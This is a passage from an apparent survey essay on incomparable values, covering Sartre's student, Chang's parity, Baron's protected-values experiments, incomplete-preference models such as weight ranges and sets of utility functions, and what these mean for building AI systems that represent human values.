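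Elizabeth Anderson argued that to value something is to take an attitude towards it that survives reflection, and that different goods call for different attitudes. People may value an endangered species as unique and irreplaceable, and pricing it means treating it as something that money could replace. Anderson also held that an overall comparison has no true answer if it serves no practical purpose. Someone who can save their dying mother only by giving up a friendship asks what they owe their mother and their friend, and gains nothing from working out which is worth more.

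Chang replies that people sometimes do need such comparisons. A museum that can afford only one of two paintings has to compare them, even if ranking all the art in the world would be silly. Anderson also excludes cases where one good is a far better example of its kind than the other, which limits the claim. The argument shows only that some comparisons are pointless or insulting, unless one accepts that a useless comparison has no true answer.

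### Sartre's student and the small improvement argument

During the Second World War, one of Jean-Paul Sartre's students had to choose between joining the Free French forces in England and staying in France to look after his mother. Suppose that he then hears of a slightly safer crossing to England. The small improvement argument has four premises:

1. Neither going nor staying is better than the other.
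2. Going by the safer crossing is better than going by the original one.
3. Going by the safer crossing is not better than staying.
4. If two options are equally good, anything better than one is better than the other.

If going and staying were equally good, then by premises 2 and 4 the safer crossing would be better than staying, which contradicts premise 3. So going and staying are not equally good. By premise 1 neither is better than the other, so completeness fails.

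Premise 3 is plausible because a slightly calmer sea should not settle whether to leave one's mother. A large improvement might settle it, since going could be clearly better if it were certain to shorten the war by a year. The argument therefore needs only a range within which small changes do not settle the choice.

Anyone who gives each option a single score has to reject premise 1 or premise 3. The scores below are invented, and the safer crossing gets one extra point.

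| Going | Going by the safer crossing | Staying | False premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 61 | 50 | 1: going is better |
| 55 | 56 | 55 | 3: the safer crossing beats staying |
| 50 | 51 | 60 | 1: staying is better |

### Four accounts of the student's problem

Perhaps one of these rows is right and the student does not know which. His mother might cope better than he fears, or he might do less good in England than he hopes. On this view, one premise is false, but nobody knows enough to say which. Someone assigning scores should keep doing so, treat the scores as estimates with a margin of error, and look for better evidence.

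Andersson and Herlitz doubt that the student's problem is a lack of evidence. They argue that neither studying the options nor asking experts would show whether duties to one's country matter more than duties to a parent. Some defenders of complete rankings appeal to language instead. Of any two people, one is at least as tall as the other, and these defenders hold that every comparative, including "better", works this way. But height is a single quantity, and it is much less obvious that, of deafness and the inability to speak, one must be at least as great a loss of health as the other.

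The philosopher John Broome thinks that "better" is vague in the way "bald" is. There may be no definite answer to whether a man is bald, even for someone who has counted his hairs. Similarly, our concepts leave open exactly how much a country counts against a mother. Each acceptable way of making them precise gives one of the three rows, and no row is the correct one. Premises 1 and 3 are never true together, so the argument fails, although neither premise is definitely false. On this view, someone assigning numbers should use several sets of scores and rely only on the results they share. Here, all three sets rank the safer crossing above the original one, but they disagree about how going compares with staying.

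Broome also argues that vagueness leaves no room for incomparability. He considers many versions of going, from a useless desk job to a mission that ends the war. Staying is clearly better than the first and clearly worse than the last. If some versions in the middle are incomparable with staying, that zone should have blurred edges. At its upper edge, "staying is better" would be false, while "going is better" would be neither true nor false. But under Broome's "collapsing principle", if it is false that staying is better and not false that going is better, then going is better. The zone therefore cannot have a blurred edge, and Broome concludes that there is only vagueness in the middle. Carlson (2004), in *Broome's argument against value incomparability*, calls the principle dubious. It does seem to assume too much, because ruling out one option as better makes the other better only if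 there is no third possibility, which is the question in dispute.

Chang, in *The Possibility of Parity*, accepts that neither option is better and that they are not equally good, but denies that better, worse and equal are the only ways two things can compare. Chang's example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative, and their fields are too different for them to be exactly equal. Chang then imagines a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, each slightly less creative than the one before, and ends with one who is plainly less creative than Mozart and therefore comparable with him. If a small difference in one respect cannot make the next sculptor in the series comparable with Mozart when the last was not, then every sculptor in the series is comparable with Mozart, including Michelangelo. Chang calls the relation between the two artists parity.

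The argument resembles the puzzle in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that the argument is persuasive because "comparable" is vague. If so, a series of harmless-looking steps can lead from a comparable pair to an incomparable one.

Raz accepts all four premises and thinks that nothing further relates the options. Chang uses "incomparable" only for such cases, so options on a par count as comparable for Chang, even though they too violate completeness. The difference matters for choice because Chang thinks a justified choice needs some comparison, which parity provides, while Raz thinks it is enough that good reasons support each option.

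Parity and incomparability cause the same problem for someone assigning numbers to options. Rabinowicz points out in *Incommensurability and Vagueness* that, on either view, no number can give an option's position in the ranking. Recording a tie would be wrong, because any small bonus would break a tie but need not make one of these options better than the other. With parity, the record should at least show that the options are broadly similar in value.

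Hesitation like the student's fits all four accounts, so examples alone are unlikely to decide between them. But only the first account allows that one set of scores is correct and the others mistaken. Under the other three, any single set of scores is more precise than the values it represents.

### The reply that every choice reveals a price

Economists reply that the student cannot both go and stay, and that what he does reveals which option he ranks higher. Monists also reject premise 1, or else premise 3. If happiness is the only basic value and has a definite amount, one option must bring at least as much of it as the other.

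The economists' reply is strong because resources are scarce. Baron and Leshner (2000) observe in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* that people who say they would never trade life for money may not have thought about crossing a street, at a small risk of death, to pick up a large cheque. Public bodies make such trades constantly. Suppose a health service runs a transplant programme that costs £2 million for each life saved, and rejects a screening programme that would save a life for £500,000. Nobody has put a price on life, but moving £2 million from transplants to screening would save four people for each one lost. If the service refuses to state how much it will spend to save a life, it still makes the trade-off, but the waste is harder to see.

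But a person can choose an option without judging it better. The student has to do something, and he may go because the boat is leaving. He may also go because he wants to become the kind of person who fights, which Andersson and Herlitz describe as creating an identity. The economist Amartya Sen's standard for rational choice permits such choices, since it requires only that no available option be better than the one chosen.

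This freedom can leave people worse off. Suppose someone chooses music over law, then swaps music for a slightly worse legal career, and then swaps that for a musical career slightly worse than the first. If the options in each pair are incomparable, each step is permissible, but the person ends up with a worse musical career than the one they gave up. They might then pay to get the first one back, and could repeat the cycle. Broome replies that choosing music over law already includes choosing it over any worse legal career, so the first swap makes sense only if the person disowns the original choice. Others point out that constant switching defeats the purpose of a career. Both replies depend on people sticking to their choices, which they can do without having ranked the options beforehand.

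A health service makes similar choices thousands of times, so it has good reason to set a rate and keep to it. Only this part of the economists' reply is right. But needing a consistent rate doesn't show that there was a correct one to discover. One service could reasonably choose £1 million per life and another £1.5 million without either making a measurement error.

### Values that people refuse to trade

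Some people refuse to state any rate at which they would trade one value for another. Baron and Spranca (1997), in *Protected Values*, call a value protected if people resist trading it off against other values, especially economic ones. In five studies, people who resisted also tended to disregard the amount of harm, to care about their own part in it, and to see a moral obligation. They often got angry at the idea of a trade-off or denied that one was needed. These patterns appeared even when participants could not tell the experimenters which values they were answering about, so a wish to look principled cannot be the whole explanation.

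Protected values are common. Lim and Baron asked more than 200 students in Malaysia, Singapore and the United States about 20 actions, such as exporting toxic waste to poorer countries. In 54.5 per cent of answers, the students said the action should not be allowed under any circumstances. When they took this absolute view, only 36 per cent agreed that it would be worse for twice as many people to do it, compared with 50 per cent when they opposed the action but would allow it for a great enough benefit.

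Absolute refusal differs from incomparability because it still involves a ranking. Someone who says that no benefit could justify cutting down an old forest ranks keeping the forest above every alternative. The philosopher James Griffin called this "trumping". No finite weight can represent it in a weighted sum, and Baron and Leshner note that if one person gives the forest infinite value, a survey's average becomes infinite too. In Raz's view of companionship and money, by contrast, neither ranks above the other.

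Researchers can test whether people share Raz's idea that merely comparing some things is a failing. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) asked 228 people to judge a hospital director called Robert. In one version, called a taboo trade-off, Robert could save a five-year-old boy, Johnny, with a $1 million transplant or spend the money on equipment and salaries. In another, called a tragic trade-off, two boys needed the only available liver. Robert decided either quickly or after long thought. The table shows participants' average outrage on a scale from 1 to 7.

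| Robert's decision | Quick | After long thought |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo: saves Johnny | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| Taboo: spends the money on the hospital | 5.14 | 5.71 |
| Tragic: saves one of the boys (average) | 4.37 | 3.18 |

Participants thought better of Robert if he took a long time to choose between two boys, but worse of him if he took a long time to choose between a boy and money, even if he saved Johnny in the end. This is good evidence that people condemn the very act of making some comparisons, but not that the options cannot be ranked, since participants plainly thought that saving Johnny was better. The tragic case, where Robert chose between two boys, is closer to the student's problem. Participants were almost equally outraged whichever boy he saved, but that would also be true if they thought the two choices exactly equal.

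Political groups differ about which trades are taboo. In another experiment, Tetlock and colleagues asked student activists about buying and selling things such as votes, body organs and adoption rights. Liberals, conservatives and socialists were outraged, while libertarians were barely annoyed. This fits Chang's worry about Raz's argument, because if a refusal to compare depends on a group's conventions, it is weak evidence about the goods themselves.

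### How far refusals soften

*Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) reports that people often accept a taboo trade-off when someone presents it as a routine or tragic one. For example, Robert could say that the $1 million would buy equipment to save other children. The trade would then be between lives, although the hospital's budget would be the same.

Baron and Leshner questioned absolute refusals in several ways. In their first experiment, 50 students judged 13 actions and called an average of 57 per cent of them unacceptable whatever the benefits. When an interviewer asked for a benefit that would justify the action, they could think of one about half the time, but only about 10 per cent of the refusals changed. A later experiment left some questions unchallenged for comparison. Absolute refusals fell from 48 to 34 per cent on the challenged questions and stayed at about 46 per cent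 on the others.

Many of the exceptions people found in that experiment involved trading like for like, such as some species for other species. A person who would let one species die out to save ten has given up an absolute rule against causing extinctions, but hasn't named a price in money. The exceptions therefore weaken the claim that a value is inviolable more than the claim that it has no common unit with money.

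Small risks had a clearer effect. Baron and Leshner asked people whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat that might cause harms such as deaths or extinctions. People who said that a given harm was unacceptable at any level still approved the wheat 43 per cent of the time when the benefit was certain and the chance of harm was one in ten million, compared with 7.5 per cent when that chance was one in ten. If a loss had infinite weight, even a tiny chance of it should outweigh any finite benefit. But Baron and Leshner acknowledge that people may treat a chance of one in ten million as zero. In their last experiment, the number of harmful events mattered as well as the probability, which is harder to reconcile with an absolute rule.

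They call protected values "strong opinions, weakly held", but this overstates their results, since most refusals survived a direct challenge. Other evidence also suggests that some protected values are firm. Tanner and Medin (2004), in *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*, found that describing outcomes positively or negatively changed the choices of people with few protected values but not of people with strong ones. In research by Tetlock that Econlib summarises, 90 per cent of respondents opposed markets in organs and adoption. About 60 per cent remained opposed even if the poor received vouchers and a high guaranteed income, and every other method had failed, so they apparently had objections beyond the ones they stated.

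Economists can include the refusal in their models. In *Do we say what we do?*, Smeele, van Cranenburgh and colleagues (2026) asked 651 people to choose between organ transplant policies with different costs and health benefits. Their model scores each policy with the usual weighted sum, then subtracts a fixed penalty if the policy saves money at the expense of lives or quality of life compared with an alternative. The penalty is the same however many lives are at stake, which fits people who object to the trade itself. But a large enough saving can outweigh it, so the model cannot represent someone who would refuse at any price.

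Some participants first read a text urging them to choose as if the costs were real. They were willing to pay less than other participants to save lives, but on average no less to avoid taboo trade-offs. Religious participants were willing to pay more than others to avoid such trade-offs, but only if they had not read the text. The objection thus seems fairly stable overall, although how much religious people will pay to avoid these trade-offs depends on how the survey introduces the question.

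Elias, Lacetera and Macis, in *Efficiency-repugnance trade-offs*, asked instead how much good a disputed practice would have to do for people to accept it. The median respondent would accept a public agency paying kidney donors if this raised the annual supply of kidneys by six percentage points. For private sales, the increase had to be thirty points, mainly because of concerns about fairness. Unlike an average, a median can be calculated even when some people would refuse however large the increase. But it does not distinguish them from people who would accept the practice for a very large increase.

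## Representations that leave options unranked

A designer who accepts that some options cannot be ranked still has to represent preferences in the program. Several representations can record that one option is better than another without placing every option on a single scale. They differ in how many pairs they leave unranked and in how much people have to specify about their values.

### Partial orders and Pareto sets

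The smallest change is to keep transitivity and drop completeness. Mathematicians call the result a preorder, or a partial order if no two different options are equally good. Evren (2012), in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, calls an option maximal when no available option is strictly better. For Sartre's student, going by the safer crossing and staying at home are both maximal, but neither is best because neither is at least as good as the other.

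Pareto dominance is the usual way to get such an order from several values. One option dominates another if it does at least as well on every value and better on at least one. The Pareto set contains every option that no other option dominates. The clinical software from Barcelona finds this set and leaves the choice within it to the user. Finding the set requires only a ranking of the options on each value, with no weights or common unit.

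But with a long list of values, Pareto dominance leaves almost every pair of options unranked. If two options have independent scores that never tie, the chance that one dominates the other is 2 × (1/2)^*m* for *m* values, which is one in two for two values, one in eight for the hospital's four, and one in 512 for Schwartz's ten. Real scores are rarely independent, but the problem remains. Pareto dominance also fails to rank some obvious cases. A treatment that saves a life and costs one euro does not dominate doing nothing, because doing nothing is cheaper.

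### Lexical priority

A lexical order ranks the values. It compares options on the first value and uses the second only to break ties, as a dictionary sorts words by their first letter and then their second. John Rawls gave basic liberties this kind of priority over economic gains. A lexical order suits someone who thinks that one value takes priority over another. Unlike a Pareto set, it ranks every pair of options, so it doesn't suit someone who finds two options incomparable.

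A lexical ordering needs no exchange rate between values, because no gain in a lower value can make up for any loss in a higher one. A self-driving car that put safety lexically above speed would never drive, since every trip adds some risk. If the higher value has a continuous scale, no single numerical score can reproduce the ordering. Each level of that value would need its own interval on the number line, but there are uncountably many levels and the line can hold only countably many separate intervals.

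Softening the rule by ignoring small differences on the first value can create a cycle. Suppose differences below 1 on that value count as ties, and options A, B and C score (5.0, 3), (5.6, 2) and (6.2, 1). A beats B and B beats C on the second value, because each pair ties on the first. But C beats A on the first value, where their scores differ by 1.2.

### Sets of utility functions that must agree

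The economist Robert Aumann showed in 1962 how to work with incomplete preferences using one utility function. The function must give a higher number to *p* than to *q* whenever the person prefers *p*, and equal numbers whenever the person is indifferent. Evren explains that maximising it always yields a maximal option. But the function also ranks pairs that the person could not rank, and nobody can tell from the numbers which rankings came from the person.

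Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, solve this by using a set of functions, *U*, and requiring all of them to agree:

*p* ≽ *q* exactly when E*u*(*p*) ≥ E*u*(*q*) for every *u* in *U*

Here *p* and *q* are lotteries, meaning options whose outcomes have known probabilities, and E*u* is the average utility of the outcomes. If some utility functions give *p* a higher average than *q* and others give it a lower one, the two are incomparable. If every function gives them the same average, they are equally good.

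The main theorem of Dubra and colleagues gives the conditions a person's preferences must meet for such a set to exist. Apart from a technical condition on the prizes, the preferences must be transitive and meet two standard requirements, independence and continuity. Independence means that a preference for *p* over *q* survives mixing both with the same third lottery in the same proportion. Continuity means that a preference that holds all along a sequence of lotteries also holds at its limit. If the preferences were also complete, one function would be enough. The set is unique except for changes that affect no ranking, such as adding a constant to a function or adding a mixture of functions already in the set.

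People may also be unable to rank options because they do not know how likely the outcomes are. *Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (Nielsen and Rigotti, 2022) describes a model of this by Truman Bewley, which uses one utility function and a set of probability distributions. One option ranks above another only if its expected utility is higher under every distribution in the set. Other economists have combined this model with one that uses several utility functions, so that a preference has to hold for every pairing of a utility function with a probability distribution.

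### A weight anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6

For a program that uses weighted sums, the set of functions can simply be a range of weights. Suppose option A scores 8 on the first value and 3 on the second, option B scores 3 and 8, and the weight *w* on the first value can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6. The totals are

A: 8*w* + 3(1 − *w*) = 3 + 5*w*

B: 3*w* + 8(1 − *w*) = 8 − 5*w*

A slightly better version of A scores 8.5 on the first value.

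| Weight on the first value | A (8, 3) | Improved A (8.5, 3) | B (3, 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.0 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 5.75 | 5.5 |
| 0.6 | 6.0 | 6.3 | 5.0 |

Neither A nor B wins at every weight, so they are incomparable. The improved A beats A at every weight but still loses to B at a weight of 0.4, which is the pattern in the small improvement argument. If the designer had fixed the weight at 0.5, A and B would have tied, and the improvement would have broken the tie.

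The program only needs to test the weights 0.4 and 0.6. The difference between two options' totals changes linearly with *w*, so an option with the higher total at both weights also has the higher total at every weight between them. With more than two values, the program checks the corners of the permitted region of weights.

The model also shows how much better A would have to become to beat B. At a weight of 0.4, A would need more than 10.5 on the first value, which is impossible on a ten-point scale, but a score of 4.7 on the second value would be enough. A designer can ask people whether they would choose A if it had that score on the second value. If they would still hesitate, the range of weights is too narrow.

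A compromise option, C, scores 5.4 on both values, so its total is 5.4 at every weight. Neither A nor B beats C at every weight, which makes C maximal. Yet at any weight, either A or B totals at least 5.5. A coin toss between A and B also averages 5.5 at every weight, so it beats C. Evren discusses a stricter rule that excludes options like C for this reason. This rule is convenient because a program can find the permitted options by maximising one weighted sum at a time, but it rules out compromises that many people would reasonably choose.

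Someone still has to justify the ends of the range. If the range started at 0.48 instead of 0.4, the improved A would beat B. The ends could come from different methods of measuring weights. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) describes experiments in which the more prominent of two criteria counted for more when people chose between options than when they adjusted one option until it matched the other. The two methods should give the same weight. Where they don't, a designer could use one result for each end, but the range would then measure the inconsistency of people's answers and might not match the weights they would accept on reflection.

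### Wang's argument about optimisers

The philosopher Kangyu Wang (2026) argues in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that AI agents built as optimisers cannot recognise hard choices, by which Wang means choices between incomparable options. Some of these agents combine several objectives into a single reward, usually with a weighted sum, which makes every pair of options comparable. Planning software for self-driving cars does this with safety, comfort, progress and energy use. Engineers tune the weights until the car drives well in tests, without claiming that the weights express a defensible ethical judgement.

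Other systems compute a Pareto set, which contains the options that no other option dominates. Wang's example is a study that simulated hundreds of rules for distributing donated livers in the United States. Sharing livers over longer distances gives the sickest patients more equal access but increases transport time and the risk of damage to the organ. The researchers identified the undominated rules and left the choice to policymakers. But a Pareto set can contain two options that are equally good, two that are incomparable, or two of which one is clearly better. A and B belong to the same Pareto set whether the weight is fixed at 0.5 or ranges from 0.4 to 0.6.

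Wang thinks this causes three problems for aligning AI with human values:

- The blockage problem: if no single set of weights is correct, a method that requires one cannot represent the values accurately. This would be true even if all ethicists agreed with one another and had no doubts.
- The untrustworthiness problem: we would be suspicious of someone who found the choice between mother and country easy, and may feel the same about a machine.
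- The unreliability problem: a person who chose Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday may have preferred it, picked it arbitrarily, or come to prefer it by thinking the choice over. A program that learns from the choice alone cannot tell which.

The second problem is the weakest, because Wang accepts that people have long used ordinary software that never identifies a choice as hard, and because suspicion of a machine doesn't show that its decisions are worse.

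As a possible remedy, Wang proposes giving an agent several reward models with slightly different weights and letting it form a preference only when they all agree. The idea comes from the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who compare an undecided person to a jury whose members each hold a different permissible ranking. Wang has not tested the proposal.

### What the set of utilities shows about the argument

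The remedy is another form of Dubra and colleagues' model. A program that compares options at weights of 0.4 and 0.6 can report that A and B are incomparable and that two identical options are equal. It does this by ordinary optimisation, searching for the weight at which each option does worst against the other. Wang's argument therefore applies to agents with a single reward and to those that only compute a Pareto set, but it does not show that optimisation itself rules out recognising incomparability.

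Wang also distinguishes the remedy from robust optimisation, a standard method for uncertain weights, partly because that method uses a continuous range while the remedy uses several exact sets of weights. This difference matters less than the rule for choosing, since using only the ends of a range gives the same result as using the whole range. Robust optimisation typically judges each option by its worst total, which is 5.0 for A, 5.0 for B and 5.2 for the improved A. Under this rule A and B are equal, and the small improvement settles the choice. The rule therefore hides an incomparability that the same weights can represent under a different rule.

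The set of utilities leaves almost no room for indifference. Two options have equal totals at weights of both 0.4 and 0.6 only if they have the same score on each value. Someone who is indifferent between a quick, expensive train and a slow, cheap one would therefore count as unable to compare them. The range of weights could also represent either values with no exact exchange rate or a designer's ignorance of the right one. Wang considers these quite different, but the calculation is the same for both.

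### Resolving a hard choice

Recognising a hard choice is different from resolving it, which Wang defines as moving from no preference to a preference by deliberating, without learning new facts. For example, Sartre's student might decide that he is above all someone who fights, and so change what matters to him. Wang argues that AI agents cannot do this because people define their objectives, and even systems that adjust their own rewards do so under rules that people designed.

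In the range-of-weights model, resolving the choice would mean narrowing the range. If deliberation raised the lower end from 0.4 to 0.52, A would rank above B. A program can easily make that change, but it is harder to say what would justify it and who may authorise it. Wang sees serious risks in letting agents narrow the range themselves. An agent that can revise its objectives may move away from the ones people intended, and its decisions become harder to explain. There may also be some trade-offs that only people should make.

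Wang nevertheless leaves the possibility open. Otherwise, an agent can hand the choice to a person or pick at random, but there may be cases where neither is acceptable. Random picking also breaks the link between the agent's internal state and its action, which would matter if we ever wanted to hold such agents accountable, though Wang notes that most philosophers doubt we should.

### What a 50–50 split can mean

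Suppose 100 people compare A with B, and 50 choose each. They may all be indifferent, half may firmly prefer A and the other half B, or they may all find the two incomparable and have picked one only because the survey required it. The Bradley-Terry model gives A and B equal scores in all three cases. Asking respondents further questions helps to distinguish them.

| Explanation | Same question a week later | B against a slightly improved A |
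|---|---|---|
| Everyone is indifferent | Many people switch | Nearly everyone chooses the improved A |
| The population is divided | Hardly anyone switches | Still about half and half |
| Everyone finds them incomparable | Many switch, unless they stick to their first pick | Still about half and half |

When people who cannot rank the options pick one arbitrarily and stick to it, their survey answers look the same as those of a population with divided preferences. A survey can distinguish the two groups only if it lets respondents say that they have no ranking.

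Giving each option a single score can produce wrong predictions for more than one pair. Suppose an improved version of A beats A in 95 per cent of comparisons, while B splits evenly with each of them. With equal numbers of comparisons for the three pairs, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores predict that the improved A beats B 66 per cent of the time and that B beats A equally often. A reward model fitted this way would rank B between the two versions of A, although the data show no preference between B and either of them.

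### Experiments that let people avoid choosing

In *Are preferences complete?*, Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006) asked participants to choose between a sure gain and a lottery with two equally likely gains. Participants came to two sessions and could either commit in the first and receive a small bonus, or wait until the second, as Danan (2005) explains in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness*. Someone who was indifferent should take the bonus, since either option would do. Enough people gave it up for the researchers to conclude that preferences were "significantly incomplete". But people may also give up the bonus because they expect their circumstances or tastes to change, even if they can rank the options today.

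In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl (2015) gave participants 21 decisions in which they could pick one of two urns or let a fair random device choose. Participants won €15 if they drew a ball of their chosen colour from the selected urn. Urn B held 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Urn A went from 100 red balls to 100 black ones over the 21 decisions, changing by five balls each time.

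The 21 decisions work as a series of small improvements. If someone who bets on red is indifferent when Urn A has 50 red balls, they should prefer Urn A when it has 55. Standard models with complete preferences therefore allow a person to choose the coin toss at most once, but about half of the participants chose it repeatedly. They hardly ever did so when the alternative to the risky urn was a sure payment, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation.

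Some people simply like to randomise, however. *Ranges of Randomization* reports that this is common and not confined to near-ties. In a follow-up experiment, Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, examined the pattern of choices among people who had repeatedly chosen the coin toss. About half of them behaved as if they had incomplete preferences, a third as if they liked to randomise, and the rest fitted both descriptions. Roughly a quarter of all participants therefore showed clear signs of incompleteness. The coin toss was labelled "I am indifferent between the two urns", so participants could not report that they were unable to compare the urns.

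Nielsen and Rigotti let people leave options unranked. Their 639 main participants compared gambles, such as one that paid $2 if a dictionary's word of the day was a verb and $14 if it was not. They could rank either gamble higher, rank the two "exactly the same", or answer "I don't know". To encourage honest answers, the researchers used each person's rankings to predict which gamble that person would want in another pair, then paid them according to the predicted gamble. The researchers left "I don't know" answers out of the prediction.

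About 39 per cent of participants answered "I don't know" at least once, but they did so in only about 3 per cent of comparisons. They seemed to understand how this answer differed from "exactly the same". When a gamble appeared against itself, 93 per cent called the two the same and less than 1 per cent said they didn't know. "I don't know" was also more common for gambles with very different payoffs, and "exactly the same" for similar ones. This weakens Wang's claim that surveys of whole populations could hardly collect such data because distinguishing incomparability from indifference takes rigorous conceptual work.

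When Nielsen and Rigotti told new participants the exact probabilities, 37 per cent still answered "I don't know" at least once. They conclude that people were mostly unsure how much risk they wanted to take, rather than unsure of the probabilities. Being unsure how much risk to take is closer to being unsure how to weigh two values.

Nielsen and Rigotti also asked participants to make the same comparisons without the last two answers. In 14 per cent of cases where participants had stated a clear preference, they now chose the other gamble. Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that such reversals reveal hidden incompleteness, which they find in 95 per cent of participants. That figure is weak evidence because each person had around 45 chances to reverse a preference, so even someone who made random errors 7 per cent of the time would probably reverse at least one.

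Two results count against the set-of-utilities model. The model implies that indifference is very rare, but participants called different gambles exactly the same in about 4.5 per cent of comparisons, more often than they said they didn't know. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) reports choices that violate completeness and transitivity together, whereas models with sets of utilities give up only completeness. Bouacida's experiment, which estimated all the options each person would be willing to choose, poses a more general challenge. Indifference was widespread, and allowing for incomplete preferences explained no more of the choices than the classical model did.

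All these experiments used small decisions, mostly about money, so they probably understate how often people cannot rank careers or medical treatments. They still suggest that designers should offer both "equally good" and "I can't rank these" as answers, and keep "I can't rank these" responses out of the data that trains a reward model.

### Choosing from the options that remain

A program that represents A and B as incomparable may still have to pick one. Spizzirri (2026) argues in *The Specification Trap* that this defeats the purpose of leaving them unranked. The system can choose from the Pareto set using a hidden weighting, which brings back the common measure that pluralists reject. It can choose arbitrarily, which Spizzirri regards as giving up the claim to be aligned with human values. Or it can ask a person every time, which is impractical at scale and shows only what that person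 chose, not what they ought to have chosen.

The objection is right that the representation cannot determine the final choice. But an arbitrary choice abandons alignment only if one option was uniquely right, which a pluralist denies. The representation is still useful because it excludes every option that is worse at all permitted weights. Choosing among the remaining options requires a further method, and each method has a drawback.

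Deferring to people keeps the decision with someone who can answer for it. Wang reports that Chang wants machines to stop and wait for human input in hard choices. That is possible when there is time to wait, as in a hospital ethics committee, but not for a car in traffic. People can instead choose a general rule in advance, as policymakers do for allocating donor livers. This is much faster, but the rule fixes the trade-off for every patient, including those whose cases nobody foresaw.

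A program can also choose openly, by a published convention such as "use a weight of 0.5" or by a random draw, and record that the options were incomparable. A fixed convention treats similar cases alike, but it brings back a single weight, and the same people may lose every time. A random draw spreads the losses, but two patients in the same condition may get different treatment, and a doctor could give them no reason for the difference. Random choice can also leave a program worse off after several swaps, like the person who kept changing careers, unless it keeps a record of what it has given up and rejects anything worse.

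The third method is a fair procedure among the people affected. In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) treat hard choices in AI design as political, because those affected have different interests and unequal power. They want developers to set up channels through which people can object and have the design changed. Unlike a coin toss or an engineer's choice of weights, this gives the losers a hearing. But it takes time, and people with more money or better organisation may dominate the discussion. Somebody must also decide who takes part and how the discussion ends, and if it ends in a vote, the problems of combining many people's rankings return.

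## When the weight of a value depends on the situation

A range of weights allows for doubt about how much a value counts, but the range stays the same from one decision to the next. Many people would say that a value counts more in some situations than in others. They could mean any of three things, each of which creates a problem for a different part of a formal model.

- The meaning of a value changes. Fairness meant balanced give and take to the single parents who used uHelp, but an even division of work in the community supporting older people. The trouble here is in the grounding. A program that moves from one community to the other will measure the wrong thing, however good its weights are.
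- The weight of a value changes. Someone may care a lot about price when choosing a restaurant and hardly at all when choosing a surgeon, although price means euros in both cases. The grounding is fine, but weights estimated in restaurants will pick the wrong surgeon.
- People's answers change with the way someone asks. Their values may be perfectly steady, and the fault lies in the data.

Letting weights vary by situation can build survey errors into a program. Suppose two surveys give different results and a designer stores a separate set of weights for each. If the difference came from the wording of the questions, the program will wrongly treat it as a difference between situations.

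### Reasons that change direction

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, the philosopher Jonathan Dancy argues that circumstances can do more than change a feature's weight. On his view, the same feature can count in favour of one act, count against another and make no difference to a third. If an act is illegal, that is normally a reason not to do it, but for someone protesting against a law that intrudes on private life, it can be a reason to go ahead. Dancy calls this view the holism of reasons, and it is the main support for moral particularism, the view that good moral judgement does not depend on a supply of principles.

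On Dancy's view, the illegality is part of what makes the protest worth doing, so a legal protest that drew the same attention might be worse. A program that treated illegality as a drawback for other reasons to outweigh would rank the legal protest higher. If it took 2 points off any illegal act and added 5 for drawing attention to a bad law, the illegal protest would score 3 and the legal one 5. No fixed weight on illegality, positive or negative, would suit both the protest and a burglary.

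The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) uses a funny remark to show how circumstances can affect the weight of a reason. An appreciative audience enables the humour to count in favour of making the remark. Offensiveness can defeat that reason, so that the humour counts for nothing. A gloomy mood that needs lifting can intensify the reason.

Dancy's opponents, called generalists, can accept this about humour and illegality and still hold that some reasons never vary. Roger Crisp, for instance, holds that being just, honest or generous always counts in an act's favour. In a formal model, all the variation is then in the grounding. Breaking the law can serve justice in one situation and damage it in another, while justice keeps a single positive weight.

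Dancy replies that even these reasons vary. Wiping a torturer's brow may be considerate, but that doesn't make the act any better. This example is less convincing than the protest, because the kindness could also count slightly in favour of the act while helping a torturer counts much more against it. The examples about ordinary features, which are what a program measures, are harder to explain away.

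### What a fuller description costs

Generalists can also reply by describing the reason more fully. A promise is not always a reason to do what was promised, but perhaps it always is when the act is not immoral and nobody extracted the promise by threats. Dancy objects that such a list of conditions has no obvious end. He also points out that the conditions are not themselves reasons, since the absence of threats doesn't count in favour of keeping a promise and only allows the promise to do so. This distinction helps explain a choice but hardly affects which choice to make, because both descriptions lead to the same act. The length of the list matters more to a designer, because every new condition requires data.

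Suppose a model has the hospital's four values, and the designer adds *k* yes-or-no features of the situation, such as whether it is an emergency or whether the patient is a child. The model needs 4 × (1 + *k*) numbers if each feature shifts each value's weight by its own fixed amount, and 4 × 2^*k* if every combination of features can have its own weights.

| Features of the situation | Numbers needed if each feature has a fixed effect | Numbers needed if every combination can differ |
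|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 16 | 32 |
| 4 | 20 | 64 |
| 10 | 44 | 4,096 |

Suppose also that each number takes ten answers to estimate. A participant who completed all ten sessions of the kidney study gave 600 answers, enough to estimate 60 numbers. That would cover every combination of three features but not of four. Covering ten features would take more than 40,000 answers from each person, and many of the combinations would be so rare that nobody had ever faced them.

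The generalist reply is much simpler if circumstances affect values in regular ways. If threats and immorality each cancel a promise, the program needs one weight and a list of two cancelling conditions instead of four weights. Many generalists accept the holism of reasons but argue that the conditions may still follow such rules. However, someone has to decide which conditions to include before collecting the data, and a condition that nobody thought of will not appear in the results.

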